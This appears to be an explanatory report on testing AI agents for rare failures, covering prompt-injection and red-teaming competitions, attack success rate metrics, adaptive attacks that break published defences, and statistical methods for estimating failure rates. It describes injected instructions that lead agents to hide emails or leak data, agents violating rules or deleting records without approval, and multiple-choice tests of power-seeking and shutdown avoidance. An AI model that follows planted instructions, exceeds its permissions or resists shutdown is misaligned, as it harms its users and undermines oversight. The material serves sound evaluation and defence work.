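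Sehwag and colleagues reply that they applied stress rather than trickery. Their messages represent constraints that are common at work and, unlike attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, don't adapt to the agent's responses. This is a fair answer to the charge of manipulation, but only records of use can show how often such situations arise.

Testers accidentally created the central condition, a task that seems to have no permitted solution, in the runs that led to the Hugging Face attack and in some of AISI's hacking tests.

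Agents also break rules when no one pushes them to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings. When neither the user nor any other character asked for a violation, violation rates ranged from 10.1% to 29.5%. GPT-5.4's rate was 11.4% without a request, 11.3% when the user asked for a violation, and 9.4% when another character pressed for one. These settings were artificial too, but the results make it harder to blame violations entirely on dramatic messages.

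The true rate could be higher or lower than the one Jiang and Tang measured. They call their results a conservative lower bound because the stakes in their tests were only hypothetical. Real work may have higher stakes, but it may also offer more options, such as asking a colleague or moving a deadline. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Operators can make their tests less contrived by building them from their logs. In a test of the agent that manages customer records, a user might need a list without duplicates by the end of the day, while the person who approves deletions doesn't reply. The tester can bring the deadline closer in steps, and run the same task with no deadline as a control. The agent should be free to report that it can't finish, and the tester should count that as a success. Supporting a claim that the agent fails at most 1% of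 the time at any one level of time pressure would still take 299 runs without a failure, but a jump in the failure rate from 2% to 30% between levels would usually be obvious after about 30 runs at each.

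## What does withstanding an attack prove?

Once attackers find the condition an agent handles worst, they can create it at will, so its rarity in ordinary use no longer protects the agent. Agent B from the first example fails in only 1% of runs under stress. If an attacker could recreate that stress 300 times, with independent results, the chance of at least one failure would be 95%. Failed attempts hardly matter to the attacker if they take little effort and nobody notices them. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the test needs people or programs that adapt their attacks to what the agent does.

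### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a café's reviews, and one reviewer has added a request for AI systems to write in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the injection has worked. The language model receives both the user's request and the reviews as text, and it may follow a sentence in a review that it should only have summarised.

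The same method can do real damage when an agent has powerful tools. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the examples of an agent that sends out its user's sensitive data or downloads and runs malicious code. CAISI also calls these attacks agent hijacking.

An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious may resist prompt injection, but it leaves the user's legitimate request unfinished. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it follows the planted instructions. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, so refusing is often right.

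A model can resist one of these threats better than the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared in its tests of agents.

### How a red-teaming exercise works

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make an agent fail. The organisers have to settle four things before it starts:

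- the target behaviours, which are the specific failures the attackers try to cause;
- the access, meaning what the attackers can see and change;
- the budget of attempts, time, money or computing power;
- the judging, which decides whether an attempt has succeeded.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. An attacker controls part of one marketing email. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

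*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An attacker may know everything about the model, including its internal workings, see only its outputs and the probabilities it assigned to them, or see only the outputs. In the email scenario, the attacker saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, but couldn't see the full descriptions of the agent's tools.

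Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. Nasr and colleagues also inspected every successful attack by hand, because an input can exploit weaknesses in an automated judge without making the agent fail.

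### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run two large public competitions to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and included both direct attacks by users and prompt injections. Dziemian and colleagues describe the second, which lasted three weeks and covered only prompt injections.

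| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt, all models | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Successes per attempt, by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The range by model for the 2025 competition comes from Gray Swan's own account. The later competition had different models and scenarios, and it usually required the attacker to conceal the attack as well as cause harm, so the similar overall rates don't mean that models stopped improving between the two competitions.

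In the 2025 competition, every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the failure rate for most models was close to 100%, and by 100 queries most had failed on nearly every behaviour.

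These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the attacks had all worked before. They apply to an attacker who starts with proven methods, while the competition figures also include failed attempts by people still looking for a method that worked.

In the later competition, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, and only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded. Even so, participants made it fail on 13 of the 37 behaviours in the final results. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of attacks that worked. For some models, the count rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

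Attacks can keep succeeding without revealing new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words and count another success. The largest group of near-identical successes contained 63 attacks, all from one person, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Such collections can also cause problems when used for training. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack.

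### Per attempt, per behaviour or per attacker

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, but that share depends on what counts as one attack. Dziemian and colleagues let participants try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The same competition also supports several different comparisons between two models:

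| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Behaviours on which the model failed at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Selected successful attacks that worked when rerun on this model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times worse by the first measure and about three times worse by the second. The first is more useful for estimating how much effort an attack takes, and the second for learning which failures a determined group can cause at all.

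An attack success rate depends just as much on what counts as success. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action and also met the other criteria, such as concealing the attack, in 0.5% of attempts. When it took the harmful action, its reply met those other criteria about 24% of the time, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% is more relevant to an operator whose requirement is "delete nothing without approval", since an unapproved deletion is a failure whether or not the user can see it.

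If attempts were independent, the earlier formula for at least one failure in many runs would give these chances of at least one successful attack:

| Attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that 1 in 20 scenarios is vulnerable, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and that attacks on the others never work. The average success rate is 0.5% per attempt, which would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. But if the attacker makes all 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario, the chance is only about 5%, because that scenario is probably not vulnerable.

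The competition results fit this pattern. Twelve thousand attempts on 37 behaviours averages about 324 per behaviour. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 behaviours should have failed at least once, but only 13 did. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that some behaviours are much harder to cause than others.

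Published results for repeated attempts also fall below the formula. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives success rates for one attempt and for up to 15. The last column is what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
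| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

However, an attacker who finds something that works can use it again, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than early ones. Zou and colleagues warn that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added to their competition late, after participants had had time to learn what worked on other models.

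Differences like these can make comparisons between published rates meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, found that even the ranking of models changed when attackers had several turns of conversation instead of one.

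### Why these rates are not real-world risks

Dziemian and colleagues warn against using their attack success rates to measure how secure a model is in actual use. Their participants knew more than most real attackers would. Participants could read the conversation and knew details such as the identifier of the email to target, which a real attacker would have to find out some other way. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

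The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That is reasonable for access, but the bound doesn't cover attackers with more skill or a larger budget than the participants, or longer exchanges in which an attacker could adjust to the agent's replies.

The rates also don't measure how often agents are attacked. An agent that reads only its owner's files may never encounter a prompt injection, while one that reads thousands of emails from strangers may encounter them every day. If 10 of those emails a day contained attacks as effective as the average competition entry, a rate of 0.5% would mean about one success every 20 days. The figure of 10 is hypothetical, however, and an operator can't assume that real attacks are as effective as the average entry.

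The success rate of attacks also varied with the agent's job. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. For Claude Opus 4.5, however, attacks succeeded more often when it operated a computer (1.1%) than when it called tools (0.6%).

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier system. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but developers can prepare a defence for the listed attacks, and a real attacker can use others. An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular defence it faces.

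Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

One of these defences, Spotlighting, marks the text an agent receives to help it tell trusted instructions from outside material. Nasr and colleagues added it to an agent in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. The researchers then used a program that repeatedly scored attacks and had a language model alter the most promising ones, which raised the success rate above 95%. In a separate contest, human attackers found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting.

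The agent and its defence were the same in both tests, so the 1% mostly measured how well Spotlighting handled the attacks on AgentDojo's list. The search found attacks that presented the harmful action as a necessary step towards the user's goal. Marking the text did little to stop these, because the agent still treated the action as part of the user's task.

A list of attacks can also be uninformative if it was collected from a weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the less robust models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. An operator who tests a strong agent only with attacks collected from weak ones should expect a nearly perfect score whether or not the agent has serious weaknesses.

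Nasr and colleagues may have given their attackers more resources than most real ones have. They assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, not what resources that would take. They acknowledge that filters which screen an agent's inputs can still stop unsophisticated attacks. A 1% rate against old attacks may therefore be useful to an operator who expects only careless attackers, but it doesn't support a claim that the agent would withstand a determined one.

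### What newer tests add

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models with six kinds of adaptive attack. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On average, the adaptive attack's success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher. This gap doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of adapting, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

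They also trained a new defence, RETA, in which the agent checks whether each action follows from the user's request. No adaptive attack succeeded in more than 3 of 40 cases (7.5%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18% on such cases. RETA's low rates also don't show how it would do against the attackers who broke an older defence, MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, but the attacks used by He and colleagues succeeded on average only 12.5% of the time on one model and 5% on the other. The two studies used different models and a different mix of attacks.

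Newer models also resist old methods better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. These were direct attacks on models rather than prompt injections against agents, but they show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

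Fixed tests become less informative as models improve, so CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing. Public competitions are one way to find new attacks. For example, Gray Swan relaunched its contest for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### An output filter with no leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine set-ups, including one with no defence, protected three secrets in a model's instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next attempts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had its built-in safety filters turned off.

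After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, only the undefended model had leaked everything. In longer runs, five defences reached a severity of at least 0.9 out of 1, which is the score for leaking all three secrets:

| Defence | Round | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 | about 390 |
| Adding security rules to the instructions | 49 | about 490 |
| Marking the user's input with tags | 84 | about 840 |
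| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 | about 2,470 |
| Placing security rules at the start and end | 277 | about 2,770 |

Scores for these defences stayed low for many rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A tester who stopped after 2,000 attacks would have missed the failure of the last two defences.

One defence never leaked in these tests. It was an output filter, a small program outside the model that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Alone or combined with the other defences, it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. The lower total would fit three runs.)

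This zero is good evidence that the filter blocked exact copies, as its programmers intended. Persuading the model to reveal a secret doesn't help an attacker if separate software then deletes the reply. The input screen was also partly outside the model, but it had to catch every way of asking for the secrets, while the output filter only had to match a short list of known text.

But the count of zero leaks is much weaker evidence that the secrets were safe. The researchers also searched the reply for exact text to decide whether a leak had occurred. Because the filter and the scoring program checked for nearly the same thing, the filter would normally block a reply before it could count as a leak. If the model had reworded its instructions or spelled out a secret one character at a time, both programs could have missed it.

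The scoring also guided the attacker. A reply that leaked a secret in code would have scored zero, so the attacker had no reason to develop that approach. Fifteen thousand more attacks of the same kind would add little evidence, because the search would still favour replies that the filter could catch.

Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reworded and encoded leaks, and that they didn't test conversations with several turns. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The experiment is still worth considering, but independent attackers should try to get encoded secrets past the filter before anyone relies on it. The result also applies only to what a model writes. A text filter wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database. To prevent that, the operator would have to limit the agent's actions.

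### When a failed attack is informative

Nasr and colleagues write that a test can't prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". When a red-teaming exercise finds no weakness, the strength of that result as evidence of robustness depends on how likely the exercise was to find a weakness if there was one.

Let w be the probability, before the exercise, that an agent has a weakness attackers could exploit, and q the probability that the exercise would find it. If the exercise finds nothing, the probability that the agent has a weakness falls to

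w(1 − q) / (1 − wq)

For an operator who starts at 50%, this gives:

| Chance of finding an existing weakness | Probability of a weakness after a clean exercise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 69% | 24% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The 69% comes from Nasr and colleagues' study, which tested human attackers and an automated search on a selection of scenarios and defences. The humans collectively succeeded in every case, so every case had a weakness, and the search found one in 69% of them. The search's chance of finding a weakness in another agent could be higher or lower.

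The rule of three can't replace this calculation. After 6,000 failed attempts, it would put an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate, but only for further attempts of the same kind, and a new attacker may try a different kind.

In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). If attacks had succeeded at the same 0.5% rate as against Opus 4.5 in the competition, we would expect about 30 successes. The result is some evidence that the assistant was harder to attack than an average competition scenario. But Opus 4.5 also withstood every attack on 24 of its 37 behaviours in the competition, so it isn't surprising that one target withstood every attack here.

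The 6,000 attempts also averaged only three per person. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, a single attacker that learned from every reply needed between 390 and 2,770 attempts to break the weaker defences. Thousands of people who each try a few ideas may cover more approaches, but few of them will develop any one approach very far. Willison was impressed by the result, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

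A failed attack may mean only that the attackers were weak. Their skill is easier to judge if they also attack a target with a known weakness. Deep and colleagues' attacker fully broke the undefended model within nine rounds, so it was at least able to extract the secrets. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants made Gemini 2.5 Pro fail on all 37 behaviours. The 24 that nobody caused in Claude Opus 4.5 were therefore possible to cause, and the participants as a group were skilled enough to do so in another model.

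Attackers who know how a defence works provide a stronger test than those who must guess. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Their search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Details of a defence can leak, and attackers can work some of them out from the agent's behaviour. Operators who keep a defence secret during testing, on the assumption that real attackers won't have the details, may therefore overestimate its strength.

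The attackers should also repeat promising attempts, because an attack that works half the time can easily fail on a single try. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same models those attacks had originally worked on, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the success rate was only somewhere above 50%.

The timing of successful attacks is also useful if the tester counts distinct methods. Suppose an exercise finds eight different ways to cause an unapproved deletion in its first 2,000 attempts and none in the next 8,000. The attackers have probably exhausted the methods they know how to look for. If they were still finding a new method every 1,000 attempts when the exercise ended, there are almost certainly more. Repairing the agent and rerunning only the eight known attacks would be a fixed test again, so the attackers need a new round of attempts against the repaired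 agent.

If no attack has succeeded, the tester can look at near misses, such as runs in which the agent prepared a deletion but didn't carry it out. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, harmless fragments of the instructions tended to leak before the secrets did. A long stretch without near misses is better evidence of robustness than a long stretch without successful attacks, though the attacker in that experiment sometimes succeeded with an approach unrelated to its earlier attempts.

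An informative negative result for the agent that manages customer records might read: "Six experienced testers, who knew the defences and could see every tool call, made 10,000 attempts over two weeks to cause an unapproved deletion. None succeeded, and the last near miss came at attempt 1,900. With the defences switched off, the same testers caused a deletion within 200 attempts." A reader could use this to judge which attackers the agent would probably withstand. "The agent blocked 10,000 attacks" would be less useful, because it could also describe a program that sent 10,000 versions of one old attack.

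## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated before release?

Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure will happen in use. Random testing does, but only for failures common enough to turn up. For example, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no instances of the target misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that only puts the rate below about 0.1%.

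Several methods try to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly, using a few hundred or a few thousand runs. Most make the failure more common, measure its rate under those conditions, and use that to calculate the ordinary rate.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

*Failure search* looks for any case in which the agent fails, and can stop at the first one. *Risk estimation* estimates how often the agent fails under stated conditions, so it has to account for every way the failure can happen. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats these as separate problems, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploring rare events from estimating them.

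Finding a failure can reveal little about how often failures will occur in ordinary use. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that an agent deletes records whenever a request contains a particular odd sentence. If no ordinary user would ever write that sentence, this failure adds almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) states that search recovers extreme failures but "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

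### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to recover the true rate.

Suppose that, in the logs of the agent that manages customer records, a database query unexpectedly returns nothing in 1 task in 10,000. The agent deletes records without approval in 20% of those tasks and never in others. Its true failure rate is 2 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary tasks would have only a 2% chance of including a failure.

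The tester instead runs 1,000 tasks and arranges for half of them to include an empty result. About 100 of those 500 fail. The raw failure rate of 10% is far too high, because empty results are 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use. Each failure should therefore count as only 1/5,000 of a failure:

(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 5,000) = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

To see 100 failures in ordinary tasks, the tester would have needed about 5 million of them.

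In general, let p(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. After n test runs, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*.

The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often empty results occur in ordinary use. If they occur in 1 task in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate. The tester can correct the estimate without running more tests, because only its weights change.

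### When the sampler neglects a kind of failure

Suppose the agent has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. In 1 task in 1,000 the customer has two accounts, and in 10% of those tasks the agent deletes one of the accounts without approval. This adds 10 failures per 100,000 tasks, which brings the true rate to 12 per 100,000.

The same test contains 500 tasks without a forced empty result, and the expected number of these that involve two accounts is 0.5. The test therefore has only about a 5% chance of including a failure of the second kind. Such a failure would have a weight of about 2 instead of 1/5,000, because such cases are half as common in the test as in use.

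| Failures of the second kind in the test | Chance | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 95% | 2 in 100,000 |
| One or more | about 5% | at least 202 in 100,000 |
| True rate | | 12 in 100,000 |

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times. But the tester will probably run it once and get a sixth of the true rate. Nothing in the results would look wrong, because the 100 observed failures all have the same small weight, which makes the estimate look precise.

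A sampler that never produced tasks with two accounts would be worse, because no number of runs could correct its estimate. The estimate is unbiased only if the test can produce every case in which the agent can fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore mixes ordinary cases into the test, which also limits how large a weight can get. In the example, ordinary cases make up half the test and keep every weight at or below about 2. This limits how much one unexpected failure can change the estimate, but it reveals the neglected failure no faster than 500 ordinary tasks would.

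### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The tester in the example knew which condition was dangerous. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to learn which conditions are dangerous for agents that almost never fail. They worked with agents trained by trial and error in two simulators. One controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over, and the other drove a car and failed if it hit a wall.

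After training for 300,000 episodes, the humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A program can't learn to recognise dangerous situations from so few failures. But earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, and the researchers already had the records from training. They used those records to train a predictor, a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from a starting position.

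To find a failure, the researchers drew many random starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew random starting positions, kept each with a probability based on its predicted risk, ran the agent from those they kept, and reweighted the results.

Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from oversampling each position in proportion to the square root of its failure probability, rather than testing only the most dangerous positions. If one position is 100 times as likely as another to cause a failure, its sampling rate should therefore be raised by a factor 10 times as large.

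| Task | Plain random testing | Guided testing | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | about 3,100 times |
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | about 200 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34 times |
| Estimate the driver's failure rate | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | about 15 times |

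The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, so the first ratio doesn't match its row exactly. An estimate counted as successful if it had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. The researchers had measured that rate separately with 20 million humanoid episodes.

The improvement in finding a humanoid failure was about 90 times as large as the improvement in estimating the failure rate. A search can stop at one dangerous position, but estimating the rate requires enough runs from all of them.

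Guided testing also helped to choose between agents that had not yet failed. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. With plain testing, 36 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the results could not distinguish between them. Guided testing made the weaker versions fail quickly, and the version it selected was more than three times as robust as the one plain testing selected.

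This approach depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the relevant positions as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. Retesting an agent on old failures can also mislead. One humanoid agent handled all the starting positions that had caused failures in training but still fell from others.

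For a language model agent, the assumption is safer when the predictor is trained on the failures of an earlier version of the same model than on those of a different, weaker model. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues transferred from Qwen3 VL, so a predictor trained on Qwen3 VL's failures would have predicted Claude Opus 4.5's poorly.

As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain and guided tests side by side. The tester uses the plain test's estimate if that test finds several failures, and the guided test's estimate otherwise. Running both takes at most twice as much testing as the plain test alone.

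### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Chance affects both which query a language model receives and how it responds, because the model can answer the same query differently each time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that have produced only safe answers can differ greatly in risk, so this probability gives the tester more information than a single pass or fail.

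Many apparently safe queries carry some risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

A few queries often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and one has 10%. If users send each query once, the last one contributes about 99% of the expected failures. A larger deployment is also likely to include queries riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, in these steps:

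1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, through the ten points. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
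5. For a deployment with n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this scale. They give reasons for this assumption but don't prove it.

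Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million, the highest is 1 in 10,000, and the fitted line passes through both:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 10^−1.78 |

In this example, every tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. Asking each test query once would almost certainly produce no failures, but 100,000 queries are forecast to include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

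### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests concerned harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

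Over a wider range of settings, with between 100 and 1,000 test queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Most of these errors must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02. Such errors could still badly mislead a developer who needs to know whether a risk is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

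The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts are also based on ten queries, so a different test sample can change them considerably.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without sampling answers. Because a model can express the same information in many other ways, they also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and checking them for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

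The forecasts were more accurate for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions about what it would do, and its answers may not match what an agent does when it has tools.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. If attackers adapt their queries to the model, or a product attracts new kinds of users, the line fitted to the old queries may not apply. Queries from a small trial or from replayed user traffic would help more with new kinds of users than with adaptive attackers.

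*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies this kind of forecast to agents that are not language models and trains them so that the forecasts become more accurate.

### Sampling from an altered copy of the model

To estimate how often a model fails on a fixed query, a tester can sample answers from an altered copy that fails more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. If the original would give a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy would give it once in 100, each time the copy gives that answer counts as 1/100 of a failure.

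Angell and colleagues build the copy by steering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They compare average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find the direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the copy refuse less often. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities for each word, or switch back to the original after the first few words.

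This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The check on these estimates used 10,000 plain samples per query, which is too few to verify much smaller probabilities.

The estimates by Angell and colleagues also show why one query isn't enough. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewrite. Estimates for many queries can, however, be used in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewritten queries to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

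The method requires access to the model's internals and a judge that recognises harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. They suggest that a simulated user could extend the method to longer conversations, but haven't tried this.

### Estimates down to one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. This changes the copy's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training signal doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, they suggest rewarding any delete command, which would include harmless attempts that the final count excludes.

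The opposite mistake is much worse. If the signal rewarded only one command, the copy might rarely delete data in the other ways the original model does. The estimate would then miss those failures and be too low, as with the agent that had two weaknesses.

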